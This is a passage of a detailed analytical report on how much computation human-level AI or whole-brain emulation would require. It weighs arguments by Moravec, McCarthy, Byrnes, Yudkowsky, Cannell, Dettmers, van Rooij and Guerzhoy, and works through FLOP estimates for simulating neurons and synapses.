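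The extrapolation also has a problem with computing power. If computers double in power every two years, they become about a thousand times as powerful in twenty, and that growth helped the researchers make their 5 or 10 percent of progress. Another 372 years at the same pace would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶, which is physically impossible. If the growth stops long before then, the past twenty years are no longer a guide to the next twenty. Someone who thinks that AI has lacked ideas, not computing power, can avoid this problem, but then has to explain why ideas should arrive at a constant rate for centuries.

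The poll's figures for language have proved least accurate. Cardie's answer implied that reaching human level would take about eighty more years from 2013. Within roughly a decade, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions at a level that few people in the field had expected so soon. Hanson had also assumed that most subfields would have to reach human level separately, but one kind of program took over the work of many of them at once. The low figures for robotics look more accurate, given how often robots still fail at housework.

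In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He later wrote in a post, *AI is Acceleration*, that recent events had taught people little more about the social impact of future AI. That remark is about AI's effects and doesn't show whether he has changed his estimate of when AI will arrive.

### Does the brain have a level to copy?

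An emulator for an old computer works because the computer has separate levels. *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (Schulman, 2009) lists some of them, from the user interface down through programming languages and processor instructions to transistors. Engineers designed each level so that people can fully explain it without looking at the others. A programmer can ignore the transistors, and an emulator can replace them with something quite different, as long as each instruction gives the same result.

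Nobody designed the brain in levels. Schulman argues that scientists divide natural things into levels to understand them, and that a complete account of one level may still need facts from the level below. Changes in brain chemistry can alter a person's thinking, so a model of electrical signals alone might leave out something essential. He also asks how accurate a replacement would have to be. A computer whose processor got 99.9 percent of its operations right would be useless, because a program runs billions of them.

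The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. He thought it absurd to suppose that the person would go on talking as before but gradually stop meaning anything by it. Schulman agrees, but only if a chip can match a neuron, because otherwise the experiment describes someone slowly dying.

Pylyshyn answered such doubts in a reply to the philosopher John Searle: "Let Searle name the level, and it can be simulated perfectly well." The inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise thought that having to model something smaller than a neuron would delay the project by only a decade or two. If computing power doubles every year, it would grow by a factor of between a thousand and a million in that time. But the roadmap's estimates rise from about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for spiking neurons to about 10⁴³ for individual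 molecules. Kurzweil's extra decade or two would therefore be enough to model the brain a level or two below the neuron, but not molecule by molecule.

A better reply is that a natural system can be simulated without its finer details even if nobody designed it that way. Engineers simulate the air flowing over a wing without following its molecules. The molecules affect the flow mostly through a few measured quantities, such as density and viscosity. An emulation could treat the chemistry inside a neuron the same way if a manageable set of numbers captured its effects.

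Supporters add that neurons are noisy, so the brain must already tolerate small errors. A physicist made this point in reply to a later post by Schulman on The New Atlantis's blog, where Schulman had answered that nobody yet knows which details are noise. The argument works best for random errors that tend to cancel out, and is much weaker for errors that push many cells in the same direction. A general anaesthetic does that, and it makes people unconscious while leaving their brains' wiring intact.

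Schulman also shares Moravec's worry that people who don't understand a copy couldn't improve or apply it, and adds that they couldn't control it. Hanson accepts much of this. In his talk he assumes that owners can switch an emulation on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but can't edit its memories or skills. He still expects emulations to do most of the world's work, because an employer can ask one to do a job, as she would ask the person it was copied from.

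## The case for an abstract program on ordinary computers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that computers had been fast enough for human-level intelligence since the 1970s, "if only we knew how to program them" (*What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). In his view, researchers lacked the understanding of thought that Hanson hoped to do without.

McCarthy gave this as his opinion and added that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the late 1970s, had a peak speed of about 160 million FLOP/s. If such a machine was fast enough, Moravec's estimate for the brain is at least 600,000 times what intelligence requires.

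### Computation in place of understanding

McCarthy argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its programmers don't understand the mental mechanisms that do the task efficiently. In chess, his example, people divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then work out how the parts affect one another. The chess programs he knew treated the board as a whole and made up for it with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in Deep Blue's case. He expected that programmers who understood the human mechanisms could reach human level with far less computation.

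Chess programs did become more efficient, but not because programmers made them think like people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes Paul Christiano's remark that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes's rough check supports this, since a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. This compares sizes, not operations per move, and chess is a much narrower task than science.

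Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, made a weaker claim than McCarthy's in Edge's *Smart Machines*. He wrote that theories of mind as elaborate as Freud's or Piaget's had been too complex for psychologists to test in controlled experiments, but that the computers of the 1990s were "powerful enough to simulate" such things. In a later interview, Minsky wanted people to have five or ten years of funding to develop "higher level, more complicated theories". He compared people to committees of competing interests. He seems to have thought that the hardware was ready, but he did not expect the missing program to be simple.

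### Wings without feathers

The usual engineering argument compares brains with birds. A bird gets both lift and thrust from flapping its wings, but aeroplane designers learned how a fixed wing produces lift and used a propeller for thrust. Like a bird, a brain also has to grow, repair itself and maintain a metabolism, but a designer working in silicon can leave out whatever serves those functions.

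The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar comparison on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, asking why anyone would want to emulate human intelligence any more than a mechanical engineer would want to duplicate a human body. But Pinker also rejected the idea of a "wonder algorithm" and expected only "better and better gadgets". Someone can accept the engineering argument and still doubt that a single lean program exists.

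Omitting growth, repair and metabolism also saves no computation compared with a brain simulation built from simple spiking models of neurons, because those models already leave them out. To need less computation than such a simulation, a designer has to find and omit computation that the brain performs only because it is made of cells.

Byrnes suggests several ways a program could need less computation than the brain. He thinks the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals. He also thinks each of the hundreds of thousands of small patches in the visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately. A program can learn it once and apply it across the whole image. He estimates that dropping irrelevant jobs, such as smell, would reduce the computation by perhaps a factor of two.

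Emulators of old games consoles show that a coarser copy can need far less computing power. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Byrnes cites an account of a programmer who needed a PC a thousand times as fast, at 3 gigahertz, to reproduce the console perfectly. Yet people in the 1990s were playing the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using less exact emulators and patches for particular games. Even the fastest PC of 2011 couldn't simulate *Pong*, a game from 1972, transistor by transistor at normal speed. Programmers could see at once whether a shortcut had spoiled a game, but it is harder to tell which shortcuts would spoil a mind.

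Aeroplanes show that once engineers have a theory of how something works, they can get the same result by a different mechanism. They do not show that the artificial version will need less energy to run. An airliner burns far more fuel than a goose, and people accept this because it carries passengers across an ocean.

### Why a brain estimate sets no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the brain's computing power can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. He argues with several opponents in the essay, including an imaginary version of Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had projected that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, and that human-level AI would come with them. Yudkowsky notes that the supercomputer arrived in 2008 without human-level AI.

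His explanation is that the date depends on three things, and Moravec could graph only one of them. Let *A*(*t*) be the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) what researchers know by then about building minds, and *R*(*K*) the computing power that people with that much knowledge would need. AI becomes possible when

*A*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

*R* falls as knowledge grows, but nobody knows how fast or has a good way to measure *K*. The brain provides a single data point, the amount of computation used by the mind that evolution built out of cells. Yudkowsky compares Moravec's inference to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

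Nobody can derive a date for human-level AI from an estimate of the brain's computation without some assumption about how good the programmers will be. The 20-watt comparison is right about that, though it is a little unfair, since operations are closer to what thinking requires than energy is.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the size of network needed to match a brain, then the computation needed to train it, and gave a median date of 2050. He objected that researchers would find methods that needed less computation and that the report couldn't describe in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged that the report had anticipated the AI boom and that its assumptions had mostly held up against its critics, but that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Comparing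 networks with brains was therefore more useful than Yudkowsky allowed, though it gave a poor date.

He was much more confident about the direction of the error. With enough knowledge, he argued, people could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain does. His main reason was that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. A fast machine can therefore use any method that a slow parallel one can, plus others that may need fewer operations.

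Like the argument about grain, this doesn't show how large the saving is. Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires. That makes it implausible that evolution perfected the brain in every respect, but it is weak evidence that the brain performs more operations than it needs, because a brain could waste energy on every signal and still send few unnecessary ones.

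### Short rules, large results

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes roughly what kind of program researchers should expect to find. He argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and offers the human cortex as proof that one exists, on the view that the cortex applies much the same learning algorithm to vision, language and everything else. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this view to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. On the rival view, evolution built many specialised modules and learning mostly adjusts them. The ferrets that came to process visual signals in their auditory cortex fit the shared-algorithm view better, though they don't rule out a good deal of built-in structure.

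Byrnes allows for some of that structure. He thinks the brain's learning depends on a number of well-chosen settings and on how its parts connect, but that a small team of programmers could get these right by trial and error. (The small size of the human genome is a related argument.)

None of this means that a finished mind is small. Let *L* be the learning rules, *D* the experience the system learns from, and *W* everything it has stored by the end:

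*W* = *L*(*D*)

Anyone who has *L*, *D* and any random numbers used in the computation can recompute *W*. So apart from that randomness, *W* can't contain more information than *L* and *D* together. If *L* fits in a thousand lines of code and *W* fills a hundred gigabytes, nearly all the useful content of *W* came from experience, and no programmer had to write it.

With standard software libraries, a programmer can write the training code for a language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in a few hundred lines. Training GPT-3 produced 175 billion numbers, which take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that a "child machine" able to learn from reading and experience would work eventually, but that programs didn't yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Programs now understand language well enough to do so, which is good evidence that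 short rules can produce broad abilities.

But a short program can require a lot of computation. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. The definition fits in a few lines, but no computer can carry it out. Short rules may make the program easier to find, but that doesn't show it would run on ordinary hardware.

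### A mind on a gaming PC

In his 2023 post, Byrnes asked what it would take to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after researchers widely know how to build one. He gave a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC of January 2023, with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

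His starting point was Carlsmith's method of counting signals. Byrnes takes the brain to have about 10¹⁴ synapses, each of which passes between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, and allows one FLOP for each spike that passes through a synapse:

10¹⁴ synapses × up to 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Carlsmith had allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP. Byrnes chose the low end partly because one model of how cortical neurons work needs little more than logical ANDs and ORs. He would then divide the total by something like 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it for a chip without simulating neurons. He admits he can't justify that number and keeps it as a safety margin. The RTX 4090 does about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which roughly matches the total even without dividing by 100.

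He estimated the capacity of human memory from GPT-3. He guessed that engineers could compress the model to 100 gigabytes, and that it would still hold 100 times as much knowledge of subjects like grammar, celebrity gossip and insects as any person does. By that estimate, a person's knowledge of these subjects takes up one gigabyte. He assigned this knowledge to about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

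In June 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He estimated that the text alone would compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also knew phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes kept his odds the same, though an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so a mind near the new limit wouldn't fit on the card.

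One commenter on the post argued that the card reaches its listed speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas each neuron connects to very few of the others. Fetching the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses from memory would then be the bottleneck, and running the model would take about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that this figure depends on having one simulated connection for each real one, which he thinks programmers could avoid. Another commenter called the memory estimate circular because it depends on the assumption that a language model of 2022 already stores everything that human-level language requires. Byrnes partly conceded a related point, that a system may need much more storage while it learns than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be wrong.

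At the estimated 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, twenty years of experience would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. If an artificial mind could learn as efficiently as a child, a thousand gaming cards could in principle give it that much experience in about a week.

No existing system learns like that, and Byrnes is confident that a von Neumann-level AI needs important new ideas. He says that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle that lets the brain run on little computation, and make up for it by using far more. McCarthy made a similar point about chess programs. Byrnes's figures are best read as an estimate of what might be possible with very good algorithms, rather than a prediction of what the first human-level system will need.

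### Eyes, ears and the 286

Moravec thought that people who called the hardware sufficient had overlooked the senses. He wrote that the claim "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing". Human eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data per second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret even a small part of it.

This is a strong objection to McCarthy's version. Moravec estimated that the retina alone would require a billion instructions per second, about six times the Cray-1's peak speed, and the retina handles only the first stage of vision. The objection is much weaker against Byrnes's version, because his ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is nearly the same number as Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, including vision. Byrnes adds that AI models already recognise speech, divide images into objects and control robots at least decently,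 and he believes each model would compress to less than a gigabyte. This is more convincing for speech and images than for robots.

Another reply is that much intellectual work doesn't need live video. Blind people do mathematics, and a page of text is a few thousand bytes. Moravec answered that reasoning draws on perception even when a person isn't looking at anything, as when a geometer finds a proof partly by picturing shapes and noticing their symmetries. Language models are evidence against this, since they learned their science largely from text. But they don't support McCarthy's view, because they needed vastly more computing power than any machine of the 1970s had.

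Yudkowsky went further than McCarthy, saying in a conversation that Byrnes quotes that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes found it plausible that a 286 would be too slow to process the sensory input. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second at 640 by 480 pixels delivers about 9.2 million pixels a second. Three operations on each pixel would take about 28 million operations a second, more than a 286 could do. The chip also can't address more than 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a person needs to know.

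Yudkowsky suggested that something like a home computer from 1995 might be the least powerful machine on which human programmers could ever run a human-level AI. He didn't know whether it would take them a hundred years or a thousand to get close to that limit.

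## The case that the best human-like program is itself too large or too hard to find

McCarthy and Byrnes both thought that a fairly lean human-like program exists and that people could find it. Moravec wrote that nobody knew whether either was true. In *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, he warned that the most efficient such programs "might exceed the power and memory of present PCs manyfold", and that devising them "might be superhumanly difficult".

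The best human-like program could be too large or too hard to find without being both. A program that adds up a day's purchases in a whole country is easy to write, but it has to read every receipt, so a billion receipts take at least a billion steps. A 128-bit encryption key, by contrast, takes up only 16 bytes, and a phone can use it to decode a message in an instant. But guessing the key would take about 10³⁸ tries, or trillions of years at a billion billion tries a second.

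If intelligence inherently requires a large amount of computation, a human-like program would still need a lot of computing power even if we had a complete theory of thought. If the program is instead small but hard to find, it might run on a phone, but nobody might ever discover it.

### Too large for which computer?

Moravec's "present PCs" were those of 2000, which did 100 million to a billion calculations per second and typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory. The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC does roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times as many operations per second. A program that needed ten thousand times the speed of Moravec's PC could therefore run on a gaming PC today. His warning about memory remains more relevant than the one about speed, since the card's 24 gigabytes are only about 200 to 400 times what the old PC had.

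In 2026 the same warning could mean that the most efficient human-like program needs far more than 10¹⁴ operations per second or 24 gigabytes, and so won't run on a desktop machine. Byrnes would then be wrong, but developers could still run the program in a data centre. The warning could also mean that the program needs more computing power than the largest data centres have, which is on the order of 10²¹ FLOP/s. Nobody could then run it at human speed until hardware improved, however well they understood thought.

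### Sensory data and busy neurons

Moravec expected the program to be large because the senses deliver a great deal of data and all the brain's neurons appear to be in heavy use.

Suppose the eyes and ears deliver 5 megabytes per second, and a program tests each byte against a thousand to a million hypotheses. At one operation per test, that takes 5 billion to 5 trillion operations per second. A PC from 2000 couldn't have kept up, but even the upper figure is about a seventeenth of what Byrnes's graphics card can do. The number of hypotheses is a guess, and each test may take many operations, so the program could need far more operations per second than this.

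It could also be much lower. A program has to read the data, as with the receipts, but it doesn't have to test every hypothesis separately. Someone looking up a word in a dictionary of 100,000 entries can open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the word, and repeat until she finds it, which takes about 17 comparisons.

The brain's energy use supports the argument from busy neurons. The brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so evolution should have favored removing idle tissue. Most neurons therefore probably do something useful for the animal. But some of that work is keeping balance or controlling breathing, and a neuron can also be part of a method that a program doesn't need.

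Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting one half of the cerebrum. Many of these children can later talk, read and walk, though usually with weakness on one side of the body. This suggests that a person can do without some brain tissue, but a factor of two is tiny compared with the range of estimates in this dispute.

### Efficient hardware and efficient methods

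Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) argues more broadly that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning that it can't be improved in one of these respects without getting worse in another. It also argues that this frontier is set by fundamental physical limits. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* calls these claims radical.

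At first sight the energy figures contradict him. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If the brain runs on 20 watts and passes 10¹⁴ signals per second through its synapses, each signal takes

20 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules

or about 70 million times the limit. Yudkowsky put the brain's excess at about half a million.

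Cannell answered that erasing one bit is the wrong comparison. A signal at a synapse has a graded strength, has to stand out from random noise, and has to travel along a fibre, which takes more energy the farther it goes. He thought these requirements account for most of the apparent waste. But the energy needed to send a signal depends on what carries it. Light in an optical fibre loses only about 5 percent of its power per kilometre, so physics doesn't require every signal to use as much energy as one in an axon. However, optical components are far larger than axons, and nobody can yet pack them as densely as a brain packs its wiring.

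If Cannell is right about all of this, engineers can't expect a chip to carry out the brain's own operations on much less than 20 watts without giving up something else, such as speed. But we still wouldn't know how many operations intelligence needs. For example, a calculator that wastes no energy on each operation could still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by adding 5,678 to itself more than a thousand times, while the method children learn at school takes 16 single-digit multiplications and a few additions.

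Cannell considered methods as well as hardware. According to the summary that Gietelink Oldenziel reproduces, his measures include circuit efficiency, meaning the circuit size and number of steps needed for important low-level tasks. But even if the brain does those tasks in few steps, we can't conclude that it plans a journey or proves a theorem in few steps, because nobody knows the minimum for those.

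The brain also works under limits that a chip designer doesn't face. It has to grow from a single cell, keep a person alive while it grows, and run on food. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as 5 million brains, so its designers can give up energy efficiency for speed. A program can also store once what the brain has to learn separately in many places, as in Byrnes's example of edge detection. Each of these differences could make a program easier to run or store than a brain on the frontier would suggest, though nobody has shown by how much.

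### When one neuron is a network

Another argument for a large program is that earlier estimates counted too little computation per neuron. Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made this case in a 2015 blog post arguing that a "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

A point neuron adds up all its inputs in one place. In a real neuron, most inputs arrive on dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body, and the branches do some processing of their own. If enough charge builds up in one branch, it can produce a dendritic spike. This may set off a full spike in the cell, or amplify signals in neighbouring branches so that one of them sets off the full spike a moment later. Ten inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a different effect from ten inputs scattered over the cell, a difference that a point neuron can't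 reproduce.

Dettmers compared this with a convolutional network, an artificial network often used for images, which looks for the same small patterns all over its input. One of its steps, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. He thought that dendritic spikes did something similar, and that a single neuron was about as complex as a convolutional network with two pattern-finding layers. Scaling this up to the whole brain, he estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s, 10 million times Moravec's estimate. He called his figure a lower bound because it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell, including changes in which genes are active.

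Some of his inputs look too high. He gave the average firing rate as about 200 spikes per second, which is 50 to 400 times the usual average in human recordings. His counts of synapses also don't fit together. He put the total at about 10 trillion, but he also gave the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000 synapses. The cerebellum has about 65 billion neurons by his count, so it alone would have

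65 billion × 25,000 ≈ 1,600 trillion synapses

That is 160 times his total for the whole brain. Purkinje cells, the largest neurons in the cerebellum, do have around 100,000 synapses each, but most of the others are tiny granule cells that typically receive only about four inputs.

Dettmers wrote that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum carries out almost all of its important functions. If so, most of his estimate covers a part of the brain that contributes much less to intellectual work. The few people born without a cerebellum usually have trouble with coordination and speech, and often with thinking, but some live fairly independent adult lives. So a program for intellectual work might be able to leave out most of what the cerebellum does.

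His figure is also a lower bound on the computation the brain does, not on what the most efficient program needs. The more complicated neurons are, the more computation it takes to copy them. An abstract program would need more computation only if it had to do the same work, and a count of biological operations can't show that it does.

Even if the figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s is correct, that much computing power no longer looks out of reach. It is slightly less than the projected peak speed of Colossus 2, though a real program would run below that peak. One copy would occupy the largest computing site in the world, so it would be useless as cheap labour but not impossible to run.

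### A theorem about learning from behaviour

The claim that the program is too hard to find needs evidence beyond its size, because people can write short learning rules and let training produce the rest of the program. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that this can't work for human-like intelligence.

They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, *b*. The examples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she has to find a program *A* no longer than some limit *K*. The program doesn't have to be good. It passes if

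Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in that situation. *B*(*s*) is the set of such behaviours, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and the vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in each set. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, that chance is 1 percent, and the program has to beat it by a small margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

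Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their theorem is that it is NP-hard. This makes it *intractable* if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproven. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. An intractable problem has no such method, and the steps may grow more like 2ⁿ. When *n* = 10, the two are almost equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. When *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need some 40,000 years to complete that many.

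The proof works by turning another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, into this one. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the input is strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara for the claim that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

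Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, she could conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would give her a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so the method can't exist.

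Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it properly. They also ruled out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and assemble the pieces would itself be a fast way to make the whole.

### Human data and arbitrary data

The argument works only if the fast method can learn from any strings and labels the person gives it. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objected that Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, and that it could do this well even if it failed completely on Perfect-vs-Chance.

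The proof assumes only that a computer can generate the examples efficiently. That condition allows labels scrambled by a cryptographic function, which nobody could learn to predict, as well as strings that no person would write. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs have edges and surfaces. According to Guerzhoy, the proof shows only that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

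He tested the reasoning by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet a convolutional network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

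A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. No known method solves every case quickly, but the cases in which each condition mentions only two variables are easy. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI at all, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. That claim is too sweeping. Engineers can use such results to decide when to stop looking for a general method, although the results don't specify how many operations a mind of fixed size would need.

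Guerzhoy also considered how someone might repair the proof by arguing that people can follow algorithms, so some human behaviour might be as hard to predict as encrypted text. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret pad of random numbers, nobody without the pad could learn to predict her ciphertext. But a program can be as capable as she is if it can encrypt messages with its own pad. People also have limited working memory and write down intermediate steps when they calculate, and learning is easier if the data include those steps.

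Repairing the argument would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn from photographs partly because their structure suits images. A method whose bias suited human behaviour could find a human-like program that a method without that bias would never find.

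Language models are further evidence against the broad conclusion. A model predicts the next piece of a text from tens of thousands of possibilities and matches the human writer's choice far more often than chance. A page of text takes up thousands of bits, so training would have been infeasible if the computation it required grew anything like 2ⁿ. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to examples like this that rigorous tests expose large differences between AI systems and people. Such differences are a good reason to doubt that a particular system is human-level, but their theorem is about doing slightly better than chance, and language models do much better than that on human text.

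Guerzhoy (2026) later added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then evolution, a physical process, either solved an intractable problem or had exponentially good luck. This is persuasive against the claim that nothing could produce such minds in a feasible time. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution selected among bodies and brains in the world over hundreds of millions of years, rather than learning from recorded examples of human behaviour.

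The remaining argument is weaker than the word "proof" suggested. No learning method can succeed on every kind of data, so success at learning human behaviour depends on regularities in that behaviour and on a method suited to them. Guerzhoy grants that nobody has proved these regularities are sufficient for human-level intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that a mind can be computable in principle but infeasible to build, and that the claim that human-level AI is inevitable therefore needs more support than the fact that brains compute.

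Even a repaired theorem might count in favour of copying the brain. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do, whereas someone with a brain scan can also see how people's neurons connect, which a proof about learning from behaviour wouldn't cover. The proof could still matter when the person with the scan fits neuron models to recordings of living cells, because this is also learning from examples, though there is much less to learn about one cell's behaviour than about a person's.

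## How much computing a neuron-level emulation needs

A neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain running at human speed would need around 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if a moderately detailed model of each cell is good enough. The largest data centres can already exceed that rate. It is harder to hold the state of more than a hundred trillion synapses in fast memory and to move signals between tens of thousands of chips. The 10¹⁹ estimate could be far too low, because nobody knows how much detail a working copy requires.

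### Counting the operations

An estimate of this kind starts from the number of parts. Each neuron and each synapse takes some number of operations every time the program updates it, so

FLOP/s = updates per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 operations per update, and steps of a tenth of a millisecond mean 10,000 updates a second. Suppose that a spike arriving at a synapse sets off a small current, which then fades. Each update then takes one multiplication to make the current fade and one addition to pass it on to the neuron. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is

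10,000 × (86 billion × 4 + 170 trillion × 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The neurons account for a thousandth of this, so the result depends almost entirely on the number of synapses, which neuroscientists know only to within a factor of ten.

For multi-compartment neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues use a model with five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels. Their synapses draw on a pool of resources that runs down with heavy use and then recovers. In the data behind their charts, a compartment takes about 69 operations per update and a synapse takes 8:

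10,000 × (86 billion × 5 × 69 + 170 trillion × 8) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses make up 98 percent of this total, so modeling each neuron with 300 compartments instead of 5 would only slightly more than double it, even though the computation for the neurons themselves would increase 60-fold.

### From populations of neurons to single molecules

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to emulate a brain at several levels of detail, and when a $1 million computer would be fast enough for each.

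| What the program represents | FLOP/s | Expected year for a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Compartments and ion channels | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in the cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| Where those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
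| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves out the last row. The first row isn't neuron-level emulation in this report's sense, since no part of the program represents a single neuron. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their workshop, most thought the right level lay between spiking neurons and small molecules. The computing estimates for those two levels still differ by a factor of 10 million.

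The roadmap's dates for the levels that need less computing were too early. In 2020, $1 million bought about a hundred of NVIDIA's V100 chips, which together ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the roadmap's forecast for 2019.

Each step down the table also needs more than computing power. A program that tracks proteins needs data on how much of each protein every part of the cell contains. Simulations of individual atoms typically cover billionths of a second or less, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect biologists to use atom-level simulations to work out the properties of ion channels, then use those properties in simpler models of whole neurons.

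### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the five-compartment model with a simpler one across four animals. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose current rises and falls after each spike. The table below applies the five-compartment model's operation counts to approximate numbers of cells and synapses, and allows 16 bytes of memory per synapse.

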